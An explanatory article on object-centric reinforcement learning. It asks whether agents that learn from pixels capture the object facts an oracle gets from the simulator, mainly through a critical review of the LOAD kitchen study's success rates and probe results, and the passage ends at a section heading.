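# Object-centric reinforcement learning: does what agents learn about objects match the ground truth?

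## Objects, oracles and what it would mean to match

Object-centric reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which agents learn to act by trial and error and describe their surroundings as a collection of separate objects. Most of these agents receive a camera image or a game screen and have to work out from the pixels which objects are present, what state they are in and how they relate. Because researchers train nearly all such agents in simulators, they can also build an oracle agent, which receives the facts about the objects directly from the simulator's records. These facts (an object's category, position, properties and relations) are called ground-truth object information.

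The oracle agent is a benchmark for agents that learn from pixels. An agent that completes its tasks about as often as the oracle may have learned the same facts about the objects, or it may have found another way to earn the reward, and we can't tell which from its score alone.

### Learning from reward

A reinforcement learning agent observes, acts and receives a number called the reward. Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and Panov (2026), in *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search*, give the standard formal version. There is a set of states and a set of actions, a transition function that fixes which state follows from an action, a reward function $R$, and a discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, $\pi$. Learning is the search for the policy with the largest expected sum of discounted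 rewards:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

The agent begins by acting more or less at random. Many agents estimate how much reward tends to follow each action and correct those estimates as they receive rewards.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Sparse-Reward Object-Interaction Tasks in a First-person Simulated 3D Environment*, Carvalho, Liang and colleagues (2020) gave agents the task of making toast in a simulated kitchen: pick up a slice of bread, carry it to the toaster, put it in and turn the toaster on. The agent gets a reward of 1 for finishing and a small penalty for every step it takes. At each step it chooses among 50 to 100 actions, and an episode can last 500 steps. Acting at random therefore rarely completes the task, and when it does, the reward doesn't show which earlier steps mattered. With the study's discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 300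 steps away also counts for only about a twentieth as much as an immediate one.

Pixels make this harder. A colour image of 300 by 300 pixels is a list of 270,000 numbers, none of them labelled as belonging to the toaster. Almost all the numbers change when the robot turns around, even though the objects in the kitchen stay as they were. Only a handful change when it flips the switch, which is the change that matters for this task. The reward isn't labelled with an object either, so the agent has to build any notion of a toaster from correlations between pixels, actions and a rare reward of 1. *An Investigation into Pre-Training Object-Centric Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (Yoon, Wu and colleagues, 2023) points to non-stationarity as a further difficulty, because the agent's experience keeps shifting as its own behaviour changes.

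An oracle agent skips the discovery of objects. It still has to learn what to do with them.

### Category, property and relation

Carvalho and colleagues divide facts about objects into categories, properties and relations. An object's category is the kind of thing it is, which in the kitchen might be a toaster or a slice of bread. A property is a state the object can be in, such as on or off, or cooked or uncooked. A relation holds between objects, such as the bread being inside the toaster.

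An agent would learn these facts in different ways. A toaster stays a toaster for the whole episode, so every view of it is evidence of its category. Its switch can change from one step to the next while the rest of it looks the same. Containment is hard to tell from either object alone, especially because a slice of bread in a toaster is mostly hidden. But the task depends on containment, since turning on the toaster is useful only when the bread is inside. An agent that encodes the category and the switch but not the relation can't tell when turning on the toaster would be useful.

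The boundaries between these categories are imprecise. For example, Carvalho and colleagues classify an object's distance from the agent as a property, though it depends on the agent's position.

### Ways of encoding a scene

An encoder is the part of an agent's network that turns an image into the numbers the policy uses. The simplest kind compresses the whole image into one vector, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers. Information about the toaster may be spread across all of them and mixed with information about the bread and the wall tiles. Yoon and colleagues note that such a vector may fail to capture how entities interact. Another kind divides the image into a fixed grid and gives each cell its own vector. A transformer, a network that compares every vector with every other, can then relate the cells. But the grid ignores the outlines of objects, so the toaster may straddle four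 cells, and one cell may hold some toaster, some bread and some worktop.

In Carvalho and colleagues' work, a separately trained vision system draws a box around each visible object and passes the cropped patches to the agent without labels. The agent still has to learn that a patch shows a toaster and that the toaster is on, but not where one object stops and the next begins. Separating objects is a good part of the problem, so a result close to the oracle's is weaker evidence about object discovery than it looks.

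Slot and particle methods don't use the boxes, so the network itself has to divide the image and give each object its own vector. Researchers call this set of vectors an object-centric representation.

### Slot attention

*Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) introduced the procedure that most slot-based agents rely on. First, an ordinary image network turns the picture into $N$ feature vectors $x_i$, one for each location, which also encode that location. The procedure then draws $K$ slots $s_j$ at random from a single bell-shaped distribution with a learned centre and spread, so no slot stands for anything in particular yet.

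Next it scores every feature against every slot and converts the scores into shares:

$$M_{ij} = \frac{k(x_i)\cdot q(s_j)}{\sqrt{D}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{M_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{M_{il}}}$$

Here $k$ and $q$ are learned linear maps that bring features and slots to a common length $D$. The sum in the denominator runs over slots, so the shares of any one feature add up to 1 across the slots, which makes the slots compete for it. Suppose a feature on the toaster's lever scores 2 with slot A and 0 with slot B. Slot A gets 88% of it and slot B 12%. If B's score rises to 2, each slot gets half, so A's share falls even though its own score hasn't changed. If the designers had normalised over image locations alone, as ordinary attention does, both slots could have settled on the toaster and neither on the bread.

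Each slot then takes a weighted mean of the features, using its shares, rescaled to sum to 1, as the weights. A small recurrent unit combines this mean with the slot's previous value to produce the new one. The procedure repeats the scoring, sharing and updating, three times in the original experiments, and the slots become more distinct over these rounds. *When Slots Compete (2026)* describes this as a learned version of soft k-means, which sorts points into clusters around moving centres.

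In the unsupervised version, a decoder draws a picture from each slot separately, along with a mask that marks where that picture should show, and blends the results into one image. Training rewards a blend that resembles the original. Because each slot has limited capacity, this favours slots that each represent a compact region. That region is often an object, but it could also be half a toaster, or a toaster together with the bread sticking out of it, because training compares images and uses no list of objects.

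Slots also have no fixed order, so any slot can hold any object. If the slots start from new random values in each frame, the toaster may be in slot 2 in one frame and slot 5 in the next. Vakhitov and colleagues deal with this by starting each frame's slots from the previous frame's values. Comparing slots with the true objects requires pairing them up first.

### Particles

A slot is a vector in which no single number has an assigned meaning. *Unsupervised Image Representation Learning with Deep Latent Particles* (Daniel and Tamar, 2022) proposed a format that is easier to interpret because it separates an object's position from its appearance. *Latent Particle World Models* (Daniel, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes the current form. Each foreground particle has six explicit numbers (two for position, two for the size of the surrounding box, one for depth and one for transparency), followed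 by a vector of appearance features. A separate particle encodes the background.

A person can therefore read the toaster's place in the image off its particle, provided one particle represents the toaster. *Hierarchical Entity-centric Reinforcement Learning with Factored Subgoal Diffusion (2026)* warns that a particle is not guaranteed to represent an object, and that one object may take up several particles. Allocating more particles makes it more likely that every relevant object has one, but requires more computation.

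The field labels are also easy to misread. "Depth" is the order in which the decoder stacks the particles when it draws the picture, not a distance in metres. There is no field for "on" or "contains bread". If the encoding holds those facts at all, they are in the appearance features or in some comparison between particles.

### Where the true facts come from

The toaster scene runs in AI2-THOR, a simulator of household rooms from the Allen Institute for AI. *AI2-THOR* (Kolve, Mottaghi and colleagues, 2017) explains that the game engine carries out each action the agent chooses, takes a screen capture and sends it back with a record of the objects' states. According to AI2-THOR's *environment state* page, the record includes each object's type, position, temperature and the containers around it, among other properties. On request, the simulator adds each object's exact outline in the image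 and a box around it. AI2-THOR's page on object types explains the entries relevant to the toast task: `isToggled` for the switch, `isCooked` for the bread, and two lists that record what is in the toaster and which containers hold the bread.

An oracle agent receives whatever its builders select from such a record. *PIGLeT (2021)*, a study of language learning in the same simulator, counts 42 attributes per object, while the oracle of Carvalho and colleagues gets 14 features. By default, the record lists an object as "visible" only within 1.5 metres of the agent, so a toaster in plain view across the room is listed as "not visible". The agent cannot interact with a sticky note on the fridge, and the record omits it.

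Atari games, the other common test bed, have no such record. Each game keeps its state in 128 bytes of memory, which the emulator exposes without labels. In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) read commented versions of the games' code to find which byte stores which variable, and released labels for 308 variables in 22 games under the name AtariARI.

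A labelled byte must still be interpreted before it describes an object. In the game Kangaroo, for example, the player's position depends on several memory values, one of which stores height as a category. In *OCAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2023) therefore convert the bytes into a list of objects, each with a category, position, size and colour. They worked out the conversion by tracking objects on the screen by colour and correlating their movements with the bytes, and by changing bytes to see what moved. They also used the colour tracker to check the memory method, which reached an average F1 score of 93.9% against it on seven games (F1 combines false and missed detections, and 100% is perfect agreement).

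Some of the disagreement arises because the memory method keeps track of objects that blink or pass behind others, even when the screen does not show them. An oracle that reads memory can therefore contain information that no single frame does, and an agent given only one frame lacks that information, however good its encoder. The screen can also show things that the oracle leaves out. Delfosse and colleagues define objects as small things the player can interact with, so the maze in Ms. Pac-Man counts as background, and an agent that receives only the list of objects has no map of the walls.

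Robot simulators work much as AI2-THOR does. *Embodied Referring Expression for Manipulation Question Answering in Interactive Environment (2022)* uses a version of AI2-THOR with a robot arm, and generates labels, positions and true outlines for more than 10,000 images from the simulator's records. The *object states* page for OmniGibson, a robot simulator from Stanford, shows that such records can be incomplete. Its "toggled on" state refers to a virtual button on the object, and the simulator may not create the state if the object's 3D model does not define what the state needs.

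### Three questions about matching

Suppose an agent working from pixels and an oracle agent both make toast in 90% of episodes. Saying that the pixel agent matches the oracle could mean that it performs as well, succeeding as often and perhaps learning as fast. The performance gap is the difference in success rate or learning speed, and anyone who trains both agents can measure it.

The claim of a match could also be about content, meaning that the agent's encoding of the scene contains the facts that the oracle received. An outsider could then recover from the encoding, for example, whether the toaster is on.

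Or it could be a claim about use, namely that the agent turns the toaster on because its encoding represents the bread as being inside. Testing this requires changing the part of the encoding that represents this fact and checking whether the action changes too. Changing the scene and watching the agent's behaviour also gives evidence, but it is less direct.

### Probes and their scores

Researchers measure the content of an encoding with probes. A probe is a small model, often just a weighted sum of the numbers in the encoding, trained to predict one known fact. Anand and colleagues first train an encoder, then freeze it so that training the probes can't change it. They fit a linear probe for each fact on 35,000 frames with true labels and test it on 10,000 unseen frames. The probe is small because a large one might compute the fact itself from fragments of information, and its success would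 then reveal little about how the encoder had organised the scene.

Probe scores need a baseline, because if the toaster is off in 95% of frames, a probe that always answers "off" is right 95% of the time. Anand and colleagues compare their results against a probe like this and against an untrained encoder whose weights are random.

For facts that vary continuously, such as the distance to the toaster, the usual score is R². With true values $y$, their mean $\bar{y}$ and the probe's predictions $\hat{y}$,

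$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y - \hat{y})^2}{\sum (y - \bar{y})^2}$$

A perfect probe has an R² of 1. A probe that does no better than always answering the mean scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. If four toasters are 1, 2, 3 and 4 metres away and the probe answers 1.5, 2, 3 and 3.5, the squared errors add up to 0.5 and the squared deviations from the mean distance add up to 5, so R² is 0.9. R² also depends on how much the true values vary in the test data. If the toasters were spaced evenly between 2 and 3 metres away, the same errors would give an R² of 0.1.

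Mean average precision suits the task of finding and naming objects. The model outputs predictions ("there is a toaster here"), each with a degree of confidence, and the scorer goes through them from most to least confident. At each point, precision is the fraction of predictions so far that are right. Suppose there are three toasters, and the predictions are right, wrong, right, right. Precision at the three correct predictions is 1, 2/3 and 3/4, and their average, 0.81, is the average precision for toasters. A toaster that the model never found would count as zero in the average. Mean average precision is the mean of these scores over all categories. A prediction usually counts as right if its box overlaps the true one by some minimum amount, but this rule is a convention, so two scores are comparable only if they use the same one.

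### How the answers come apart

If the toaster in a kitchen always stands in the same corner and always starts switched off, an agent can learn to carry the bread to that corner, put it in and choose "turn on" without encoding whether the toaster is on. The agent matches the oracle's success rate, even though a probe of its representation finds no information about the switch.

Suppose an agent has an encoder trained to reconstruct the image, and the scene contains a toaster with a red lamp that lights when the toaster is on. The encoder has to keep the lamp's state to reconstruct the image, so a probe recovers "on" or "off" almost perfectly. The policy may still choose "turn on" after every "put", whether or not the lamp is lit. Or the agent may encode the bread, the switch and whether the bread is in the toaster, act on all of them, and still fail half its episodes because it gets stuck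 behind the table.

Real agents show gaps of this kind. In *When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning*, Ferraro, Nakano and colleagues (2025) built a particle-based world model, a network that predicts what will follow from the current observation and an action. It reconstructed robot scenes about as well as DreamerV3, a strong world model without separate objects, and better by one measure of perceived similarity. But policies trained on its particles did worse than DreamerV3's. They learned to reach a cube but struggled to grasp and lift it. The study used two training runs per condition and scored the reconstructed images rather than probing the model for facts about the scene, so it supports only the modest conclusion that reconstructing a scene well does not ensure a good policy.

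The clearest evidence about what agents use, as opposed to what they encode, comes from Pong. In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) tested agents trained on the ordinary game in a version whose only change was that the opponent's paddle stood still after returning the ball. The agents' average score fell from 16.0 to −12.6. Agents trained on the altered game from the start reached 18.1, so the change had not made the game harder to learn. The original agents had been following the opponent's paddle, whose position usually correlates with the ball's. Maps of which pixels influenced their decisions had also highlighted the ball, which made the policy look sounder than it was. Delfosse and colleagues did not probe the agents' encodings, which may well have contained the ball's position.

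## The kitchen experiment that set a learning agent beside an oracle

Carvalho and colleagues measured the performance gap between a pixel agent and an oracle in the simulated kitchen, then probed the pixel agent's encodings for the facts the oracle had received. Their study, posted in October 2020, introduced this combined comparison, and later benchmarks have applied it to other encoders. Comparisons with object-supervised models are a little older. OP3, the system in *Entity Abstraction in Visual Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, learned object vectors without supervision and stacked blocks better than a model that had object supervision.

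### Eight tasks in one kitchen

All eight tasks take place in the same AI2-THOR kitchen, and each agent trains on one task at a time. Three are slicing tasks (bread; lettuce and tomato; apple, potato and lettuce), in which the agent must first find and pick up the knife. In the other five, the agent toasts a slice of bread, cooks a potato on the stove, fills a cup with water, makes a salad, or puts an apple on a plate and the plate on a table.

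The tasks are hard for different reasons. The cup is translucent, so it looks different against every background. Slicing three things involves four objects, and each cut adds more pieces to choose from. In the apple task, the agent must learn that moving the plate also moves the apple. Toasting, cooking and filling all require putting one object in or on another and then changing a property. Carvalho and colleagues found that containment and changing properties were the best signs of a difficult task. But their oracle had its lowest success rate on slicing three things, which they list as requiring neither.

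At each step the agent receives a grey image of 84 by 84 pixels, its own coordinates and rotation, and a small grey patch for each of up to 20 objects. An object gets a patch if it is in the agent's line of sight and covers more than 50 pixels of the original camera image. The agent then either makes one of eight movements or picks a patch and one of eight interactions: pick up, put, open, close, turn on, turn off, slice or fill. With ten objects in view, that makes 88 possible actions. The agent has no information about which interactions suit which objects, so it can attempt unsuitable ones, such as slicing the fridge.

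Each step carries a penalty of 0.04, so the penalties for 26 steps add up to slightly more than the reward of 1 for finishing. The penalty encourages speed, but it is the same for useful and useless steps. Each episode starts at one of 81 positions in the room, chosen at random.

Each agent had 500,000 steps to learn a task, equivalent to 1,000 episodes of the full 500 steps. Carvalho and colleagues chose this limit because an agent with oracle information needed that many steps. An agent that "fails" in this study therefore did not learn the task in the time the oracle agent took, but it might have learned with more. The researchers trained every agent five times per task, with different random seeds.

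### The oracle's 14 features

For each object, the oracle receives 14 facts from the simulator in place of the picture patch:

- its category
- which object it is inside, and which object is inside it
- its distance from the agent in metres, and whether it is visible
- whether it is toggled (switched on), open, picked up, sliced, cooked, broken, dirty or filled with liquid
- its temperature, as cold, room temperature or hot

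For a toaster with bread in it, the features would include "toaster", "contains a bread slice", "not toggled" and "0.8 metres away".

The list includes an object's distance but not its direction, so to walk to the toaster, the oracle has to use the camera image and its own coordinates, which the other agents also have. This may not be hard, because the room never changes and a learned route to fixed coordinates may be enough.

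People chose these 14 features by hand, and other features might work better. Carvalho and colleagues used them for comparison because they let the agent learn all eight tasks within the budget. The oracle is therefore a strong reference point, but a pixel agent can in principle do better.

### How LOAD chooses an action

The pixel agent that Carvalho and colleagues proposed is called LOAD (Learning Object Attention and Dynamics). It has a policy, which chooses actions, and an object model, which predicts what will happen to each object. LOAD uses the object model only to improve the encodings during training, not to plan.

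An encoder turns each picture patch $i$ into a vector $z_i$ of 512 numbers. A separate encoder turns the camera image and the agent's location into a context vector $z_\kappa$. At this point the vector for the toaster depends only on the toaster's own patch. To decide whether turning it on is worthwhile, the agent also needs to take the bread into account, and it does so through attention:

$$A(z_i, Z) = \sum_j w_{ij}\, z_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_l \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d})}$$

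Here $Z$ is the set of all object vectors in view. Learned linear maps turn these vectors into queries $q_i$ and keys $k_j$, each of length $d$. If the toaster's query matches the bread's key much better than it matches the other keys, then $A$ for the toaster is mostly a copy of the bread's vector.

LOAD then estimates a Q-value for every pair of object and interaction. A Q-value is the discounted reward that the agent expects if it takes a given action now and follows its policy afterwards. For interaction $b$ on object $i$,

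$$\hat Q(s, b, i) = f_{\text{int}}\big([\,z_i,\; A(z_i, Z),\; z_\kappa\,]\big)_b$$

where $f_{\text{int}}$ is a small network with eight outputs, one per interaction. The agent runs it once for each patch, so it can handle any number of objects and needs no labels for them. A similar network gives Q-values for the eight movements, with the context vector supplying the query. Most of the time the agent takes the action with the highest value, and occasionally it takes a random one in order to explore.

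The agent learns these values by comparing each estimate with a slightly better-informed one. After an action $a_t$ with reward $r_t$, the target is

$$y_t = r_t + \gamma\, \hat Q_{\text{old}}(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})$$

where $a_{t+1}$ is the best next action by the current estimates and $\hat Q_{\text{old}}$ is an older copy of the network, which keeps the target steady. The loss, $L_{\text{DQN}}$, is the squared difference between $y_t$ and the estimate. When the agent first makes toast, only the value of the final action rises. The value of putting the bread in the toaster rises on a later update, because its target depends on the value of what comes next. Credit moves back through the episode in this way, and it has a long way to go if the agent wandered for 300 steps beforehand. To speed this up, the agents in the study also train on a second store of experience that holds only successful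 episodes.

### The object model as a classification problem

Even with that help, the encoder can learn little from the reward. The object model adds a task that has a correct answer at every step. Given an object and the agent's action, the model must pick from a set of alternatives what the object will look like next.

For each object $i$, the model produces a prediction

$$D_i = f_{\text{model}}\big([\,z_i,\; A(z_i, Z),\; z_a\,]\big)$$

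The vector $z_a$ describes the action. To form it, LOAD maps the chosen patch and the chosen interaction to vectors of equal length and multiplies them element by element, so "turn on the toaster" and "turn on the stove" get different vectors. The right answer, $z_i^+$, is an encoding from the next time step. The wrong answers, $z_1^-, \dots, z_K^-$, are encodings of randomly chosen object pictures. The loss is

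$$L_{\text{model}} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\sum_i \log \frac{\exp(D_i \cdot z_i^+)}{\exp(D_i \cdot z_i^+) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp(D_i \cdot z_k^-)}\right]$$

The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right answer. The full training objective is $L_{\text{DQN}} + \beta L_{\text{model}}$, where the weight $\beta$ is set to make the two terms similar in size.

An example with invented numbers shows why this can teach the encoder about properties. Suppose the agent has just turned on the toaster, and the prediction scores 2 against the encoding of the lit toaster and 0 against each of four wrong answers. The right answer gets a probability of 65%, and the loss is 0.43. Now suppose one of the wrong answers is a picture of the same toaster switched off, and the encoder gives "on" and "off" the same vector. That wrong answer also scores 2, so the probability of the right answer falls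 to 42% and the loss rises to 0.88. Training can lower the loss by giving the two states different vectors. Telling a toaster from an apple reduces the loss in the same way, so training with the object model also encourages the encoder to represent categories.

With ten objects in view, the model has ten such problems to solve at every step, while each episode has at most one successful ending. The model also uses the same attention as the policy. Attending to the knife helps it predict that "slice" will change the apple, and the policy can use that link when it estimates the value of slicing.

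The agent has no identifiers for objects, so LOAD guesses the "right" answer by taking the patch in the next frame whose encoding is most similar to the object's current one. If the apple has just left the view, LOAD will match it to something else. The matching is also biased towards patches that look unchanged, although the model should learn about changes. Carvalho and colleagues don't report how often the matches were correct, but the probe results below suggest that they were correct often enough.

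### The agents LOAD had to beat

Three other pixel agents used the same policy network as LOAD. One of them, called the reward-only agent here, had no extra training task, so its encoder learned from the reward alone.

Another agent's extra task came from the Object Contrastive Network (OCN), which *Online Object Representations with Contrastive Learning* (2019) introduced. The original method takes several views of a scene and trains a network to give the same object similar vectors in each view and different objects different vectors. It starts from a large network already trained on the ImageNet photo collection. The vectors come to represent what stays constant across views, such as shape and colour, rather than lighting and background. The kitchen version uses two consecutive frames as the views and the same small encoder as the other agents.

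That change matters because the agent may have acted between the two frames. If it turned on the toaster, OCN's training pulls the vectors for "off" and "on" together, although the agent needs to tell them apart. Carvalho and colleagues suggest this explains OCN's poor results. It can't be the whole explanation, because a method that discards only what changes should still be good at categories, and OCN was worst at those.

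The third agent took its object model from COBRA (Watters, Matthey and colleagues, 2019), an agent that explores without a task, learns a model of objects as it goes, and then uses the model to search for good actions. COBRA's original setting was a flat world of simple shapes, all in view, where objects differed only by category. Carvalho and colleagues used COBRA's object model but not its search. The model compresses each patch into a vector, reconstructs the patch from that vector, and predicts how the patch will look one step later. It cannot take other objects into account. The published formula doesn't show the agent's action as an input either, and if the action really was missing, the model could not have predicted when a toaster would light up.

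COBRA's model also learns by comparing pixels. The water in a translucent cup may alter only a few of the 1,024 pixels in its patch, so ignoring it adds little to the model's error. LOAD compares vectors instead, and a small visual difference can matter a great deal if it separates the right answer from a wrong one.

### Area under the success curve

Carvalho and colleagues paused every 25,000 steps to measure each agent's success rate over 5,000 steps, which gives about 20 points on a learning curve. They averaged the curves of the five runs, computed the area under the average, and expressed it as a percentage of the oracle's area. With equally spaced measurements this is close to

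$$\text{percent of oracle AUC} = 100 \times \frac{\sum_t \bar s_{\text{agent}}(t)}{\sum_t \bar s_{\text{oracle}}(t)}$$

where $\bar s(t)$ is the mean success rate at measurement $t$ and AUC stands for area under the curve.

Here is an invented example with only five measurements.

| Success rate (%), invented data | 100,000 steps | 200,000 | 300,000 | 400,000 | 500,000 | Percent of oracle AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
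| Oracle | 20 | 60 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 100 |
| Slow learner | 0 | 20 | 50 | 80 | 90 | 69 |
| Early plateau | 40 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 91 |

The slow learner eventually matches the oracle but scores 69%, while the agent that plateaus early scores 91% despite never exceeding a 70% success rate. The measure combines how fast an agent learns with how good it becomes, so a score above 100% can come entirely from a quick start. It therefore makes sense to read the score alongside each agent's highest success rate.

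The individual points are also imprecise, because an agent that fails every episode gets through only ten episodes in 5,000 steps. A single lucky success would raise its measured success rate by about ten percentage points.

### How close LOAD came

By this measure, LOAD came closest to the oracle on six of the eight tasks, and on two tasks it passed 100%. Carvalho, Liang and colleagues (2020) reported in *ROMA*, the July workshop version, that an earlier form of the agent reached at least 80% of the oracle's sample-efficiency on seven of eight tasks, while the next best method did so on two.

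These are the highest success rates, in percent, that the agents reached during training on three of the tasks, with standard errors over the five runs.

| Agent | Toast bread | Fill cup | Slice apple, potato, lettuce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 93.3 ± 2.3 | 95.2 ± 0.4 | 80.2 ± 10.8 |
| LOAD | 91.1 ± 2.1 | 94.5 ± 1.0 | 81.9 ± 4.4 |
| COBRA's object model | 15.1 ± 13.5 | 35.0 ± 19.3 | 71.7 ± 16.2 |
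| OCN | 3.0 ± 1.9 | 38.2 ± 20.9 | 43.4 ± 16.3 |
| Reward-only | 48.5 ± 18.2 | 96.3 ± 0.7 | 23.5 ± 14.7 |

On the remaining five tasks, LOAD finished between 2.4 and 6.0 points below the oracle. COBRA's object model did about as well as LOAD on three of them (slicing bread, slicing lettuce and tomato, and making salad).

Carvalho and colleagues write in their main text that the oracle had the highest success rate on every task, but their results include two exceptions, both in the table above. LOAD led the oracle by 1.7 points at slicing three things, which is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. The reward-only agent's lead of 1.1 points on the cup task isn't convincing either, so both results are better described as ties. It is still surprising that the reward-only agent, which had no extra training task, tied with the oracle.

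The reward-only agent's standard error of 18.2 over five runs means a standard deviation of about 41 points between runs. It made toast about half the time on average, but some runs learned the task well and others hardly learned it at all. LOAD's runs on the same task differ by about 5 points. The object model therefore helps partly by making training on this task more reliable, so that it works nearly every time.

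The authors suspect that LOAD passed 100% because its object model trains the attention between objects. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. The oracle has no comparable training task, so it differs from LOAD in both the information it receives and how it trains. Giving the oracle its own object model would have separated the two effects. Because the oracle lacks one, the gap between LOAD and the oracle understates how much true object information would help an agent trained the way LOAD is.

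The tuning, by contrast, may have favored the oracle. Carvalho and colleagues tuned the shared policy network, including its learning rate and layer sizes, on the oracle agent. They tried 12 combinations on the cup task and 20 on the apple-and-plate task, and kept settings that brought the oracle above 90% on both. They report that performance was sensitive to these settings. They then used the same settings for all the agents and tuned only the extra training tasks, with four combinations for LOAD's object model and six each for COBRA's and OCN's. An agent that learns from pictures might well need a different learning rate from one that receives a list of facts, so the tuning may explain part of the gap between the pixel agents and the oracle. This possibility makes LOAD's results look better and the other agents' failures look less conclusive.

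All the pixel agents received boxes around objects. These boxes also determine what an agent can do, because it acts by choosing a patch. If the detector had missed the toaster, the agent could not have turned it on. Every object above 50 pixels gets a patch, which is equivalent to having a detector that never misses a sizeable object, and the study did not test any agent with a worse detector.

### Probing for the oracle's facts

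To explain why LOAD did better than the other methods, Carvalho and colleagues conjectured that an agent learns well when its encoding captures the facts the oracle receives. They checked this by fitting linear probes to the trained encoders of LOAD, COBRA's object model and OCN.

Carvalho and colleagues needed labelled pictures of objects in many different states, and an agent's own episodes would have contained few of those. So they wrote a program that started from templates such as "place X in Y", "fill X with Y" and "cook X in Y on Z", filled in every combination that the objects' properties allowed, and tried each one to see whether the simulator's physics permitted it. The program teleported the agent to a suitable spot in front of each object so that it didn't have to walk there. This produced 156 tasks and 2,353 recorded interactions, including failed attempts. They added 4,000 interactions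 by an agent acting at random, trained the probes on 80% of the data and tested them on the rest.

The scores below are mean average precision in percent, with standard errors across the eight tasks.

| Encoder | Category | Properties | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOAD | 88.6 ± 3.5 | 98.6 ± 0.3 | 94.3 ± 0.6 |
| COBRA's object model | 79.8 ± 2.8 | 73.4 ± 8.9 | 83.1 ± 5.8 |
| OCN | 39.2 ± 8.2 | 66.5 ± 8.5 | 69.1 ± 9.0 |

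LOAD leads in every column, and its lead over COBRA is largest in properties. This fits how the two object models learn, and it is good evidence that LOAD's encoder distinguishes an object's states when the object is viewed from a convenient spot. Some of the views came from teleporting to a chosen place and angle, so the scores may be higher than they would be for the views an agent gets while wandering.

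The absolute values are harder to interpret. For a yes-or-no fact, random guessing gets an average precision equal to the share of cases where the answer is yes. Carvalho and colleagues report neither these shares nor the score of an untrained encoder, so OCN's 66.5% for properties could be well above chance or close to it. They also don't explain how they divided the data into training and test sets. If steps from one sequence ended up in both sets, some test pictures would be near copies of training pictures.

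The probes also cover at most nine of the 14 features the oracle receives: the category, six properties and two facts about containment. The six properties are all yes-or-no facts, so they can't include distance or temperature. Distance matters because the agent can only use objects within 1.5 metres, and an agent that can't judge distance will waste steps trying to turn on a toaster across the room.

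Containment loses detail in the same way. The oracle receives the identities of the container and the object inside it, while the probe only predicts whether an object is inside something and whether something is inside it. The toast kitchen also has a fridge and a microwave. A bread slice in the microwave gets the same label from the probe as one in the toaster, although only the slice in the toaster is about to become toast. An encoder could score 94.3% on this test without distinguishing the two.

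### Removing information and attention

In the most direct test of which facts matter, Carvalho and colleagues trained an oracle that received only each object's category. In the training allowed, it failed to learn the tasks that require using objects together while their properties change.

This is stronger evidence than the probe scores, because the experimenters changed the information and kept the rest of the agent the same. It shows that knowing which object is the toaster isn't enough. But they removed 13 features at once, including distance and whether the agent is holding the object, so the result doesn't show whether the agent needed the properties, the containment or something as basic as what was in its hand.

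They also removed the attention between objects. An ordinary deep Q-network, which has no such attention, learned none of the tasks they tried within the budget, and neither did a version that received the average of all the object vectors. The average contains some information about the bread, but the agent can't use it to pick out the bread when considering the toaster. When they kept attention in the policy and removed it only from the object model, the agent reached about 70% success, compared with more than 90% for the complete LOAD.

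### From decoding to performance

Carvalho and colleagues argue that LOAD performs well because its encodings capture the oracle's facts. They mostly call this a hypothesis, but beside their table of probe scores they go further, calling the scores evidence that good representations are "responsible for its strong task-learning performance".

The probe scores cover only three methods. LOAD ranks first on all three kinds of fact, COBRA's model second and OCN third. Three methods can be ranked in only six ways, so even a perfect match between decoding and performance could plausibly be a coincidence. The match isn't perfect, because on the cup task OCN reached 38.2% and COBRA's model 35.0%, the reverse of their probe order, although the errors are large enough to make this a tie.

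The potato task is a bigger problem. The agent must put a potato in a pot and turn on the stove, which the study lists as involving containment and a changing property, just like toasting. If COBRA's model fails at toast because its encodings capture properties poorly, it should fail at potatoes too. But COBRA reached 88.6%, close to LOAD's 91.7%. Perhaps its encoder for the potato task happened to be good. The standard error of 8.9 on its property score suggests that its encoders varied a lot from task to task. Property scores for each task would show whether this explains the result, but the study gives only the averages.

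LOAD's object model also trains the attention that the policy uses, while COBRA's and OCN's extra tasks train only the encoding of single patches. LOAD's lead could therefore come from better attention as much as from better encodings. With attention removed from its object model, LOAD reached about 70%, well above COBRA's model on toast or the cup but well below the complete LOAD, which suggests that both contribute. Carvalho and colleagues don't report probe scores for that version, so it isn't clear whether its encodings were also worse.

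The largest gap in the argument is that the reward-only agent was not probed. It filled the cup in 96.3% of episodes at its best, while COBRA's model reached 35.0% with an encoder that captures at least some of the oracle's facts. Adding COBRA's training task made the agent much worse at filling cups. It also made the agent worse at making toast (15.1% with the task, 48.5% without), but the toast figures vary so much between runs that this difference is less certain. The encoder may have learned what it needed about cups and sinks from the reward alone, and COBRA's task of redrawing patches may have interfered with that learning.

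The other possibility is that the cup task requires very little knowledge of objects' states. The episode ends as soon as the cup is full, so the agent never has to act on the fact that a cup is full. It has to find the cup, carry it to the sink, put it down and choose "fill", always in the same kitchen and with its own coordinates available. An agent could do most of that by learning where to go and in what order to act. A probe could help distinguish the two explanations. If the reward taught the encoder about containment, a probe on the reward-only agent should recover whether the cup is in the sink about as well as a probe on LOAD does. If the agent relies on locations and the order of actions instead, the probe could do poorly even though the agent fills cups at the oracle's rate.

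## Benchmarks that compare learned object representations with the true state

In the kitchen study, every pixel agent received boxes around the objects, and only three methods trained the encoder on anything besides reward. Yoon and colleagues tested a much wider range in 2023, running eleven encoders and an oracle on the same tasks. The pixel agents received whole images with no boxes. The oracle's lead over them depended heavily on the task, and on one task it depended even more on the network that read the object information.

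### Five tasks and eleven encoders

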